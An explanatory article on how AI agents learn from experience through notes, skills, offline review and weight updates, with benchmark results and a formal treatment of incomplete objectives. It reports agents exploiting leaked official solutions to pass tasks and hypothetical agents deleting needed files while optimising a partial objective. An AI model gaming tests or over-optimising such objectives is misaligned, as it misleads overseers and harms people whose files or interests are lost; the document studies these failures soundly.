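On Thursday, a designer writes that half the images in a client presentation have vanished. The agent searches the transcript, works out that the presentation linked to images in the folder it moved, and revises its judgment of the move. Then it writes a note for next time. A note reading "Never move design folders" would prevent a repeat but also rule out many harmless moves. "Before moving any folder, check for documents that link to it" would allow those moves and cover other departments too.

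Three months later the drive is full again, and the manager starts a new session. The note helps only if the harness loads it or the agent finds it. By then the company may have bought software that repairs links automatically, in which case the agent should revise or delete the note.

Much of this work began with two systems from 2023. Reflexion had a language model write comments on each failed attempt and read them before trying again. Voyager, which played Minecraft, saved working code in a library and reused it.

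### Deciding before the results are in

The main difficulty is that the agent must judge whether it succeeded and decide what to keep before it knows what later tasks will need. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) compares this to Kierkegaard's remark that people can understand life only backwards but must live it forwards.

Keeping a note amounts to a forecast. Its value is roughly

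Value = p × b − c,

where p is the chance that a later task will need it, b is the benefit if one does, and c is the effort of writing, reading and maintaining it. We can reuse the units of the folder calculation, in which a question to the manager cost 1 and the loss of a sole copy cost 200. Suppose c is 0.5. A note about where the printer drivers are might have a 40% chance of saving one question, so its value is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. A note that one server has no backup might have only a 2% chance of mattering, but if it saves a sole copy, its value is 0.02 × 200 − 0.5 = 3.5. An agent that kept whatever it expected to use most often would keep the wrong note.

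Success can be even harder to judge, since the manager's thanks on Friday can mislead a language-model agent as easily as they can mislead AERA. After being thanked, the agent may note that folders nobody has opened for six years are safe to delete. It may then follow that note in several more clean-ups before a lawsuit reveals that needed files are gone.

### What to write down

Anthropic tested its Claude models on a task that avoids the second problem, because the agent learns immediately whether it was right. According to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an account from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each attempt, Claude saw the correct answer and could write to a *memory store*, a set of files it could read in later sessions. Every question began a new session, so nothing else carried over. Ideally, Claude would record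 a mistake, guess its cause, test the guess and write down a rule.

The older models stopped partway through the cycle. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses, while Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the cycle. Most of its entries contained a rule and the model's reason for trusting it, along with earlier answers and warnings about pitfalls. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박, 2026) reports that memory raised average scores from 0.564 to about 0.82 for Opus 5, from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5, and from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5. The two newest models gained less than Opus 5, but they scored higher without memory.

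More explicit instructions helped an older model, Sonnet 4.6, which often failed to test its guesses and, less than half the time, read its files before answering. When the researchers told it to do both, its score nearly doubled, 机器之心 reports. Sonnet 5 read its files first about nine times in ten without being told to. But telling Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures removed most of the benefit they got from memory. One likely reason is that these notes leave out what worked. An office agent relying on them would know which folders had caused trouble, but not which checks had made a deletion safe.

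The game *Pokémon Red* gave Claude much more freedom over what to record. 机器之心 compares the memory folders of two models after about 10,000 steps:

| Model | Files | Folders | Badges won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 413 | 225 | 1 |
| Fable 5 | 9, plus a top-level file | 2 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. These records went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its effort on them. Around step 10,000, it started its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine, and made no move in the game.

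Fable 5 wrote down plans, routes and strategies that it would otherwise have had to work out again, and left out its money and position, which the screen showed every turn. Likewise, the office agent should store the manager's promise to keep the designers' drafts until June, which it couldn't learn from a list of files, but not folder sizes, which it can look up in seconds.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of good notes, because Fable 5 is a far stronger model in other ways too. Giving each model the other's notes would be a better test.

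Even Fable 5's notes could be doubtful. After seven failed throws at an easy-to-catch Pokémon, it changed the timing of its button presses, caught the creature, and recorded the new timing as a fix. But the timing may not have mattered. If every throw had a one-in-three chance, seven misses in a row would still happen about 6% of the time, and the next throw would succeed a third of the time. To find out, the agent would have to try both timings many times. A language model may write down the first plausible explanation as a fact, whereas AERA kept several rival explanations and counted their successes.

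Developers should also check how much of an improvement comes from memory. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, which introduced Anthropic's file-based memory tool in 2025, reports a 39% improvement on an internal search test when memory was combined with *context editing*, which removes old tool results from the model's context. Context editing alone gave a 29% improvement, so memory added about 8% over context editing alone (1.39 / 1.29 = 1.08).

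### Searching old sessions and saving skills

An agent can put off some decisions about what to keep by saving whole transcripts and searching them later. If the lawyers ask in March about the 2015 contracts, the transcript may show which folders the agent deleted, even if it didn't think the list was worth noting at the time. But the agent has to know there is something to look for and choose search terms that match the old wording. A search for "broken links" might miss the designer's complaint about vanished images. Once it finds the right transcript, the agent still has to draw the lesson from a long record.

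The agent can also use transcripts to check a note. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* that Anthropic doesn't expect memory to fully replace searches of the original sessions.

A *skill* is a reusable procedure, usually written instructions and sometimes a script. After several clean-ups, the office agent might save a skill that finds duplicate files, confirms that their contents match, looks for documents that link to them, and lists the duplicates it proposes to delete. The next clean-up would be faster and more consistent, and a programmer could test the script on a copy of the drive.

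The skills an agent saves can contain hidden assumptions. If a saved script treats any folder called "Backup" as a backup, it will misclassify a folder with that name that holds the only copy of a project. The agent may not notice, because it has less reason to inspect each folder when it follows a familiar procedure. A good skill therefore includes a check that its assumptions still hold.

### Reviewing notes between jobs

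An agent can do worse with outdated notes than with none. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

One remedy is *offline review*, in which a process rereads past sessions between tasks and corrects or reorganises the memory store. Anthropic calls this "dreaming" and announced it in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) as a scheduled process that developers could try from May 2026. The process has more information than the agent did when writing a note, because it can also see what happened afterwards.

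机器之心 describes a mistake from *Pokémon Red* on which Anthropic tested offline review. The player has to cross Mt. Moon from west to east, and a one-way drop near the western entrance leads back to the road the player came from. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark but wrongly noted that it was east of the mountain instead of west. After leaving the building, Claude recorded Mt. Moon as finished and then fell down the drop. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude concluded that it had merely walked too far west.

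The researchers ran an offline review on the folder containing the false note. Claude compared the note with the session records, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, it went back through Mt. Moon and reached the next city. In the run with the false note, Claude never reached that city. It fell back to the earlier road three times, tried to give up, and retreated to a town before the mountain.

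The review worked because the session records contained evidence that the note was wrong. Offline review can't catch a mistake that the records don't show. If the transcript of the Friday clean-up ends with the manager's thanks, a review will find that it supports the note about six-year-old folders. To catch the mistake, the review would need to run again after the lawsuit, with access to the lawyers' complaint.

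Offline review can also combine many documents into a *wiki*, a set of linked pages on particular subjects. Anthropic tried this on about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Agents running Opus 5 wrote and corrected pages over as many as 128 sessions, and the researchers scored the answers to 25 questions. 机器之心 gives these results:

| Sources available to Claude | Share of scoring criteria met |
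|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Search and wiki | 61% |

The wiki was therefore more useful as a guide to the files than as a replacement for them. Using both brought a modest gain of eight percentage points on 25 questions and saved about 20,000 tokens (pieces of text that a model processes) per question. If each of the 128 sessions used 500,000 tokens, building the wiki would take 64 million tokens, and Claude would have to answer 3,200 questions to save that many.

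A wiki is most likely to help when the answer is spread across several documents. On 24 questions about mergers, more than half of which needed several files, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone, according to 机器之心. In another legal task, where a single file often held the answer, the wiki did not clearly help. For one set of ten documents, Claude wrote 68 wiki pages, which took up 1.77 times as much space as the originals.

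The agents also need to know what the wiki is for. In a simulated company purchase, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries. The resulting legal brief covered 41 of the 57 required facts, or 72%. Claude reflected on the failures and rewrote the instructions to give each contract its own page, with its terms copied word for word. 杨 reports that the score rose to 100%. Because Claude revised the instructions in response to failures on this task, the perfect score is stronger evidence that it can fix a known weakness than that it would do as well on new contracts.

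The harness loads some important notes at the start of every session, so the agent doesn't have to know to look for them. According to 机器之心, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file. A false note in that part of the file affects every session, and models follow long instruction files less reliably. The office agent might put "check for links before moving a folder" in the main file and the location of the printer drivers in another.

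### Changing the model itself

Notes, skills and reviews leave the model's weights as they were. A weight update trains the model further, for instance on examples from its own work. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, state the goal as choosing weights θ that minimise the total error over every task so far:

min over θ of Σₜ E[L(f_θ(x), y)]

Here t runs over the tasks, x is an input, y is the right output, f_θ(x) is the model's output, and L measures the error. The sum includes old tasks, but a trainer may have data only for the latest one. Suppose further training cuts the office agent's error on videos from 0.5 to 0.2 but raises its error on contracts from 0.1 to 0.6. The total error rises from 0.6 to 0.8, although anyone who measures only videos sees an improvement. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it also affects other kinds of cumulative learners.

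Chen and colleagues compare several remedies for forgetting. Trainers can mix old examples with new ones, which counters forgetting directly but requires storing old data, some of it possibly private. They can penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, which needs little storage. Or they can freeze the original weights and add new modules for new tasks. This protects old skills well, but the model grows, and lessons from one task may help less with another.

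The coding tool Cursor shows how training on experience from deployment can work. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

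0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor has a huge number of users, who accept or reject suggestions within seconds. By contrast, an office agent may clear a drive only once a quarter and wait months to learn about a mistake. Even for Cursor, acceptance doesn't prove that the code was right.

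Training can also teach a model to use notes better. Engram gave models a fixed set of notes and trained them by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for the resources they used. The tasks involved a simulated law firm, a simulated office-supplies business, and Engram's own workspace. Another agent wrote the notes, so the models learned when to read them and when to check the original files, but not how to write them. For example, a note might show that newer installation instructions had replaced the old ones, but the exact commands were only in the current document.

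After training, the same models using the same notes were 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate on new tasks. Training cost about 5% to 30% as much as building the notes. One trained model still did better than its untrained version after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, which suggests that it had learned general habits as well as the contents of particular files. Engram has a commercial interest in these results, and its models practised on prepared tasks rather than on their own deployment. The experiment also does not show whether a model can learn to write good notes. *Memex(RL) and the Memory We Already Run* (2026) describes work at Accenture that goes further in this direction by training an agent to manage a short summary and an index to fuller records.

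### Choosing a method

The methods differ in how much they cost, how easily people can inspect or undo what the agent learned, and how widely the lesson applies:

| Method | Cost | Inspection | Reversal | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and rule files | Cheap to write, but they take up context whenever the agent reads them | Easy | Delete or edit the note | Depends on the wording and the model's judgment |
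| Search of past sessions | Storage, and a search for each task | Easy for one session, hard for thousands | Delete the record | Weak, since the agent must draw the lesson each time |
| Skills | Some effort to write and test | Fairly easy | Restore the old version | Good for similar jobs |
| Offline review | Extra sessions between jobs | Compare the files before and after | Restore the old files | Can combine lessons from many jobs |
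| Weight updates | Data, training and new tests | Hard | Restore the old weights; removing one lesson is hard | Potentially the widest, with a risk of forgetting |

A note is the best choice for a lesson such as "the legal folder is off limits", because the agent may need it tomorrow, the lawyers may change the rule next month, and the manager should be able to read it. A weight update makes more sense for a habit that should apply across many offices, such as checking for a backup before deleting anything.

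Companies can make notes still easier to inspect and reverse. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes Anthropic's hosted memory service, which logs the agent and session each memory came from. A company can also give agents read-only access to a shared store. But, as with AERA's models, removing a bad note doesn't restore files that an agent deleted because of it.

### The case for an era of experience

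In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that experience should become AI's main source of knowledge. They think models trained on human data are approaching the limits of what they can learn from it, because developers have already used much of the best data and it doesn't include discoveries people haven't made yet. An agent can keep generating new experience, and that experience becomes more useful as the agent improves. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

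Some researchers expect future agents to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and to act on the world directly as well as through dialogue. These agents would also learn to plan from the results of their actions, so their reasoning would not have to imitate human reasoning.

The argument depends most on where rewards come from. Human raters often judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so they can reward a plan that merely looks good and overlook a better one they don't understand. Silver and Sutton would base rewards on measured consequences instead. A health agent, for example, could learn from a person's heart rate, sleep and activity. People's feedback would still adjust which measurements counted. The office agent's reward might start with free space, then give more weight to requests for missing files after the manager complained about them.

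The argument is strongest for work like AlphaProof's, where a computer can check each attempt quickly and reliably. The shared drive gives slower and less complete feedback, and the agent can't learn from a lost contract until someone has lost one. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts on its own for long periods. The office agent could get some of this feedback more safely by archiving files for a month before deleting them. If a colleague asks for a file back, the agent learns that it mattered and can still restore it.

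## How much do agents improve with experience?

To measure how much an agent improves with experience, Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, recommends comparing it with an agent that has the same model and tools and does the same jobs but loses its memory after every task. Any consistent difference between the two then comes from what the first agent kept in memory. A success rate alone isn't enough, because an agent that clears the shared drive without a mistake 95% of the time may have been just as good on its first day, and its success rate could rise just because the later jobs were easier.

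### Gain, plasticity, stability and transfer

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call this difference *gain*. To compare different kinds of work, they divide it by the room for improvement:

Normalised gain = (average with memory − average without) / (best possible average − average without)

Suppose the office agent does five clean-ups for the design department and then five for the legal department, and 1 is a perfect score:

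| Job | With memory | Memory wiped |
|---|---|---|
| First design job | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Next four design jobs, each | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| First legal job | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Next four legal jobs, each | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The agent averages 0.75 with memory and 0.60 without. Its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.40, so its normalised gain is 37.5%.

*Plasticity* is the ability to learn new things, and *stability* is the ability to keep and reuse old ones. Asawa and colleagues measure stability on the first job in each new setting, when the agent can use only its earlier experience, and plasticity on the jobs after that. In the example, the eight later jobs contribute 1.6/4 = 40% and the two first jobs contribute −0.1/4 = −2.5%. The loss on the first legal job suggests that the agent applied a habit from the design department that didn't suit the lawyers. Checking directly whether it still remembered the designers'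 rules would require sending it back to the design department.

*Transfer* is improvement on tasks the agent hasn't seen before. If the agent scores 0.62 on the finance department's drive and a copy with no memory of earlier tasks scores 0.60, the transfer is only 0.02, even though the agent learned a lot about the first two departments.

### Jobs that reward memory

Asawa and colleagues built six series of jobs in which the early jobs reveal something useful for the later ones. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer earns 1 − queries/15. An agent that remembers the layout may need one query instead of three. Halfway through, a reorganisation of the database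 makes some of this knowledge obsolete. In the other five series, agents map radio channels, work on a codebase, forecast furniture sales, estimate survival rates from clinical studies, and play poker against opponents with fixed habits.

The researchers compared several ways of keeping experience. An agent could keep the whole conversation, or rewrite a notepad after each step. It could also use Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically, or ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons. These are some of the results:

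| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Whole conversation | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Whole conversation | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13.30 |

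Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole conversation works better than dedicated memory systems. That was true for Sonnet 4.6, but the memory system Mem0 did just as well with GPT-5.4, and the notepad was slightly ahead with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though within the margin of error. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad was best at carrying lessons into a new setting, while keeping the conversation helped the agent adapt more once it was there.

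The averages don't show how much results differed between jobs. On the database questions, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.55 with memory and 0.21 without. On the clinical studies, most systems learned almost nothing. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it treated each hand separately, but only 115 when it kept a notepad.

The results also depend on how much later tasks can reuse from earlier ones. *AGENTCL*, by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, compared two kinds of task series in coding, research and language reasoning. The first was designed so that later tasks could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or workflows. The second had no such guarantee, and good and bad memory designs performed almost the same on it. Memory often helped little on this second kind and sometimes made performance worse. An office whose clean-ups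 have little in common should therefore expect less from an agent's memory than the scores in the table suggest.

### Remembering a puzzle and getting better at puzzles

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) separated memory for familiar tasks from transfer to new ones. It used ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to work out from examples the hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. Agents saw each of 25 puzzles eight times, always with a new grid. They lost 1 point for each example they requested, 1 for each wrong answer and 16 for failing to solve a grid. An agent that remembered the rule could therefore solve a returning puzzle without losing any points.

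Afterwards, the researchers froze the agents and tested them on new grids for the 25 familiar puzzles and on 100 unfamiliar puzzles. They measured how much of its forgetful twin's spending each agent saved. If the twin spent 4 points per grid and the agent spent 3, the agent saved 0.25. The main agents ran in a harness called prime-agent with one of two fairly small models, GLM-5.3 Flash or the weaker Qwen3.5-9B:

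| Learner | Saved on familiar puzzles | Saved on unfamiliar puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM, standard harness (three runs) | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| GLM, no harness, automatic replay of earlier examples | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| GLM, instructed to save a tested program for each puzzle | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, standard harness | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, with every file GLM had saved in its prompt | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Qwen, weights trained to imitate GLM | 0.57 | 0.29 |

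In the standard harness, GLM saved less than a simple program that stored the examples it had already bought and showed them again. But GLM did very well when told exactly what to store. The larger GPT-6 Luna followed the same pattern, saving nothing measurable in any of three standard harnesses but between 0.62 and 0.72 on familiar puzzles with the instructions. These agents could use memory, but they were poor at deciding what to put in it, and the harnesses' own prompts didn't help enough.

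Saved notes and programs worked well for familiar puzzles but did little for unfamiliar ones, even when Qwen had everything GLM had written. Changing the weights helped with both. After training, Qwen solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 13 to 26 before. Part of this gain came from learning to operate the harness, since untrained Qwen solved more puzzles without it. But expert instructions raised untrained Qwen's score to only 22 to 33, so the training probably taught it something about puzzles as well.

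The training also required a stronger model for Qwen to imitate, and the researchers' first attempts to train Qwen without one failed. A company that already uses the best model available has no stronger model for it to imitate.

### Ordinary work without a fresh start

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that weren't designed to reward memory. The agents did series of tasks from two existing benchmarks, each series in a single session, keeping the conversation and files from earlier tasks. They did up to 20 tasks in a row from GAIA2, which simulates a personal assistant's work with email, calendars and contacts, and up to 40 from SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software issues. The researchers compared each result with the same model's result on the same task in a fresh session.

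On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within 2 percentage points of their usual scores, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. Experience therefore didn't make any of them noticeably more accurate. It did make them quicker, as all three wrote 20% to 60% less output per task. (The total cost may not fall as much, because the models also had to read a longer history.)

The agents also became less consistent. GPT-5.4's average score on the software issues fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of issues it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. Consistency matters to an office manager, who runs each clean-up only once.

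Keeping more of the history lowered scores on the software tasks. When Froger and colleagues raised the limit from 200,000 tokens to a million, all three models fell below their fresh-session scores, by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek. Keeping the whole conversation was often the best choice in *Continual Learning Bench*, but that benchmark was designed so that earlier jobs were relevant to later ones.

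Training can reduce the problem. Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model, originally lost 20.2 points on the software issues when it worked without resets. Reinforcement learning on separate assistant tasks did not reduce the loss, which was 21.9 points afterward. Training on six assistant tasks in a row at the end of a long session reduced it to 6.0 points, even though the training included no software tasks. Most of this improvement came from practice with long histories, since training on single tasks that followed a long session reduced the loss to 6.3 points. Training on several tasks in a row mainly made the model more efficient.

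A gain in score can also come from learning the wrong thing. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded, a configuration error left the official solutions readable in the project's hidden history. Agents working without resets found them during the early tasks and solved every task from the third onwards. The same agents never used the solutions in fresh sessions. Any measure of gain based on those scores would have counted this as a very large improvement from experience.

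### Why experience often doesn't help

Agents sometimes save the right note but don't see it when they need it. In Lenton and colleagues' main run with GLM, a familiar puzzle returned 175 times, and on 154 of those occasions GLM had already saved a note about it. But the harness displayed at most six notes at the start of each session, before the puzzle appeared, and the right note was among them only 40 times. On those 40 occasions, GLM solved every puzzle and used 10.6% of its budget. On the other 114, it used 23.7%, about the same as a copy of GLM with no memory of earlier sessions. In the same harness, notes outlast a session only if the agent marks them as global, which GPT-6 Luna never did in 600 sessions.

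Agents may also ignore what they retrieve. In one set of tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memories an agent retrieved included the correct, up-to-date value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that Bronsdon cites, in which outdated notes were worse than none. In the test, one tool works for a type of task until a hidden change, after which only another tool works. After the change, a system that only added notes scored 0.210, while one with no memory scored 0.309. A system that replaced old notes with newer ones also scored 0.210, because it wrote a note only after a success and kept failing with the old tool. A system that withdrew a note after repeated failures scored 0.950. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model to make the choices, so these figures show how a memory rule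 can fail, but not how often a real agent would be misled.

Language models can mistake outdated facts for current ones. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer a question using four statements. When they replaced an irrelevant statement with an obsolete version of the fact in question, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and to 87.8% for the newer Qwen3-14B.

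Correcting a false note may not be enough if the agent has already drawn conclusions from it. The office agent might record that the lawyers have copies of the 2015 contracts, and then that the contracts are safe to delete. Correcting the first note leaves the second in place. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), models answered 90.7% of questions correctly when the researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, and 99.6% when the researchers also removed the conclusion.

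Agents also generalise too quickly from a single case. In the furniture series, an agent decided that its sales forecast for a king-size bed frame in New York had been too high, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year for the next five years. A round later it decided that this was too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580. It overlooked the long-run trend both times. Rewriting notes frequently can have a similar effect. *Useful memories become faulty* reports that when GPT-5.4 was forced to reorganise its memory after every step, it often merged lessons from unrelated types of puzzle. When it could decide for itself when to reorganise, it eventually kept the six types apart, but only after 568 examples.

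Saved scripts can preserve such mistakes. In one of Froger and colleagues' series, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The agent reused the script, including its limit, in later tasks. Across the three models, runs using scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs using scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. The researchers didn't assign the scripts at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

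Agents often keep outdated beliefs because they never check them. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) found that models allowed only limited checking often relied on a rule from memory even though a later record had withdrawn it. Better methods for choosing what to check restored accurate decisions.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that an agent can run a rule in its notes against its records to see where the rule fails if the rule is written as code, but not if it is written in prose. For example, the office agent could write "files unopened for six years are safe to delete" as a script and run it on the files as they were a year ago. If colleagues had since asked for some of the files the script selected, the rule would need to change.

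### Do agents learn what people want?

Most of these tests measure how well an agent learns about unknown circumstances and unknown means. The database questions are about where information is and how to read it, and a saved program for a puzzle is a means of solving it. In each case the designers decided what counted as success before the agent started, so an agent could do well on all of the tests without getting better at recognising unstated ends, such as the manager's wish to keep sole copies.

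Some tests do cover preferences. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* introduces AgentMemoryBench, which tests memory for tasks and for a user's preferences together, because the two develop side by side in real use. Zhou and colleagues included a series in which a user's preferences change and new feedback contradicts the stored profile. After a complete reversal, memory that only grows scored 0.138, far below the 0.837 scored with no memory. Their best system, which tested new notes before using them and withdrew contradicted ones, scored 0.872, only slightly better than no memory.

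This series tests whether a system can keep a known type of preference up to date. Each preference has a labelled slot, and the system has to find the slot's current value. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method is harder to apply when a conflict between two memories is only implicit. If the office agent's profile had slots for preferred file format and time of day, feedback could correct both. But the agent couldn't record that the manager cares about sole copies until someone added a slot for it.

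A test on the shared drive could omit the slots. Over ten monthly clean-ups, a manager would restore some of the files the agent had archived and leave the rest archived, without explaining why. The researchers would know the manager's real priorities, score each clean-up against them, and compare the agent with a copy that has no memory of earlier clean-ups. The manager would also need to make an exception in some months, because only an agent with memory can mistake a one-off request for a standing preference.

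## What goes wrong when the objective holds only some of the intended values?

An office agent might get steadily better at clearing the shared drive while its objective still leaves out keeping files that have no other copy. Free space is a real benefit, but leaving out an intended value can still do considerable harm, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out mathematically when it does.

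In the model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, that each measure something the principal cares about. The true value U(s) of a state s is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is always better. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up some of the available resources. Each attribute has a minimum value.

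The principal can't change the world directly and has to work through an agent, whose objective includes only J of the L attributes, with J < L. The agent gradually raises this objective until it is as high as the resources allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the method it uses, so their results don't depend on the agent being clumsy or malicious.

They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. As the algorithm raises these two evenly at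 the expense of the others, the total climbs to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being have reached zero. (The starting numbers are made up, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found an eventual loss whichever two attributes the designers rewarded.)

### Better at first, then worse

An even smaller example shows why such a decline is easy to miss. Let a be the amount of free space on the shared drive and b how well the drive preserves the files people need, scaled so that a + b = 100. The true value is √a + √b, and the agent's objective counts only a.

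| Free space, a | Preservation, b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 14 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 64 | 36 | 14 |
| 81 | 19 | 13.36 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

Starting from (36, 64), the agent at first makes the drive slightly better, because the manager did need more space and the first files it deletes matter least. The true value peaks at (50, 50), returns to its starting level at (64, 36) and drops to 10 when nothing is left to delete. The final loss of 4 is about 28 times the largest gain.

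Someone who checked the drive before a reached 64 would find it better than at the start, and the agent's score would have risen the whole time. Early improvement therefore doesn't show that optimizing the objective further is safe. A successful trial on ten folders is evidence about those folders and similar ones, but the files that remain are likely to be the ones people need more.

### How much the principal can lose

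If the agent's work settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources for something the objective includes. This would raise its score, so the state wouldn't be final.

This isn't always terrible, because the floor may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of value u, let F(u) be the set of possible states that are worth at least u to the principal:

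F(u) = {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

The theorem states that F(u) is compact for every u if and only if any incomplete objective can be arbitrarily costly, in the following sense. Take any level u, any continuous objective that strictly increases in each of its J < L attributes, and any omitted attribute k. Then there is a number B such that, if the floor of k is below B, maximising the objective eventually brings the true value down to u or lower. (If the agent's score only keeps returning towards its maximum instead of settling there, the true value keeps falling back to u or lower.)

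A compact set is closed and bounded. F(u) is always closed because U and C are continuous, so the condition only requires F(u) to be bounded. This means that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the state either impossible or worth less than u.

The proof is easiest to follow in the example. Suppose b can fall below zero, with each unit below zero reducing the value to the principal by one unit. For instance, b might include the company's legal position, which the agent can keep damaging after the last contract is gone. The sum a + b is still 100, so a can now exceed 100. Among states worth at least 0, the highest possible a is about 110.5, where b is about −10.5 and the true value is √110.5 − 10.5 ≈ 0. Every state with a higher a is worth less than 0. If b can fall below −10.5, an agent that continues until its score can't rise any more must end up in one of those states.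 If the lowest possible b is −100, the agent ends at a = 200, where the true value is about −86.

The general proof works the same way. A continuous objective has a maximum on a compact set, so there is a highest score the agent can reach while the true value stays at u or above. If k can go low enough, the agent can beat that score by reducing k a little more.

Compactness matters because some omissions are harmless. If the true value were a + b instead of √a + √b, the agent could trade one for the other, unit for unit, and the total would stay at 100. If it were a + 2b, an agent that counted only b would always increase the total, while one that counted only a would reduce it by one with every unit traded. So when F(u) isn't compact, at least one incomplete objective avoids the guaranteed loss, but others may still be ruinous.

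Diminishing returns are usually enough to make the condition hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the value of a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses up:

Sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

F(u) is compact for every u if three conditions hold: as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and tends to zero; U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute; and each extra unit of an attribute uses at least a fixed minimum of resources. The first condition seems realistic for the drive, since the first 100 gigabytes of free space may save the payroll, while the tenth 100 gigabytes will probably sit empty.

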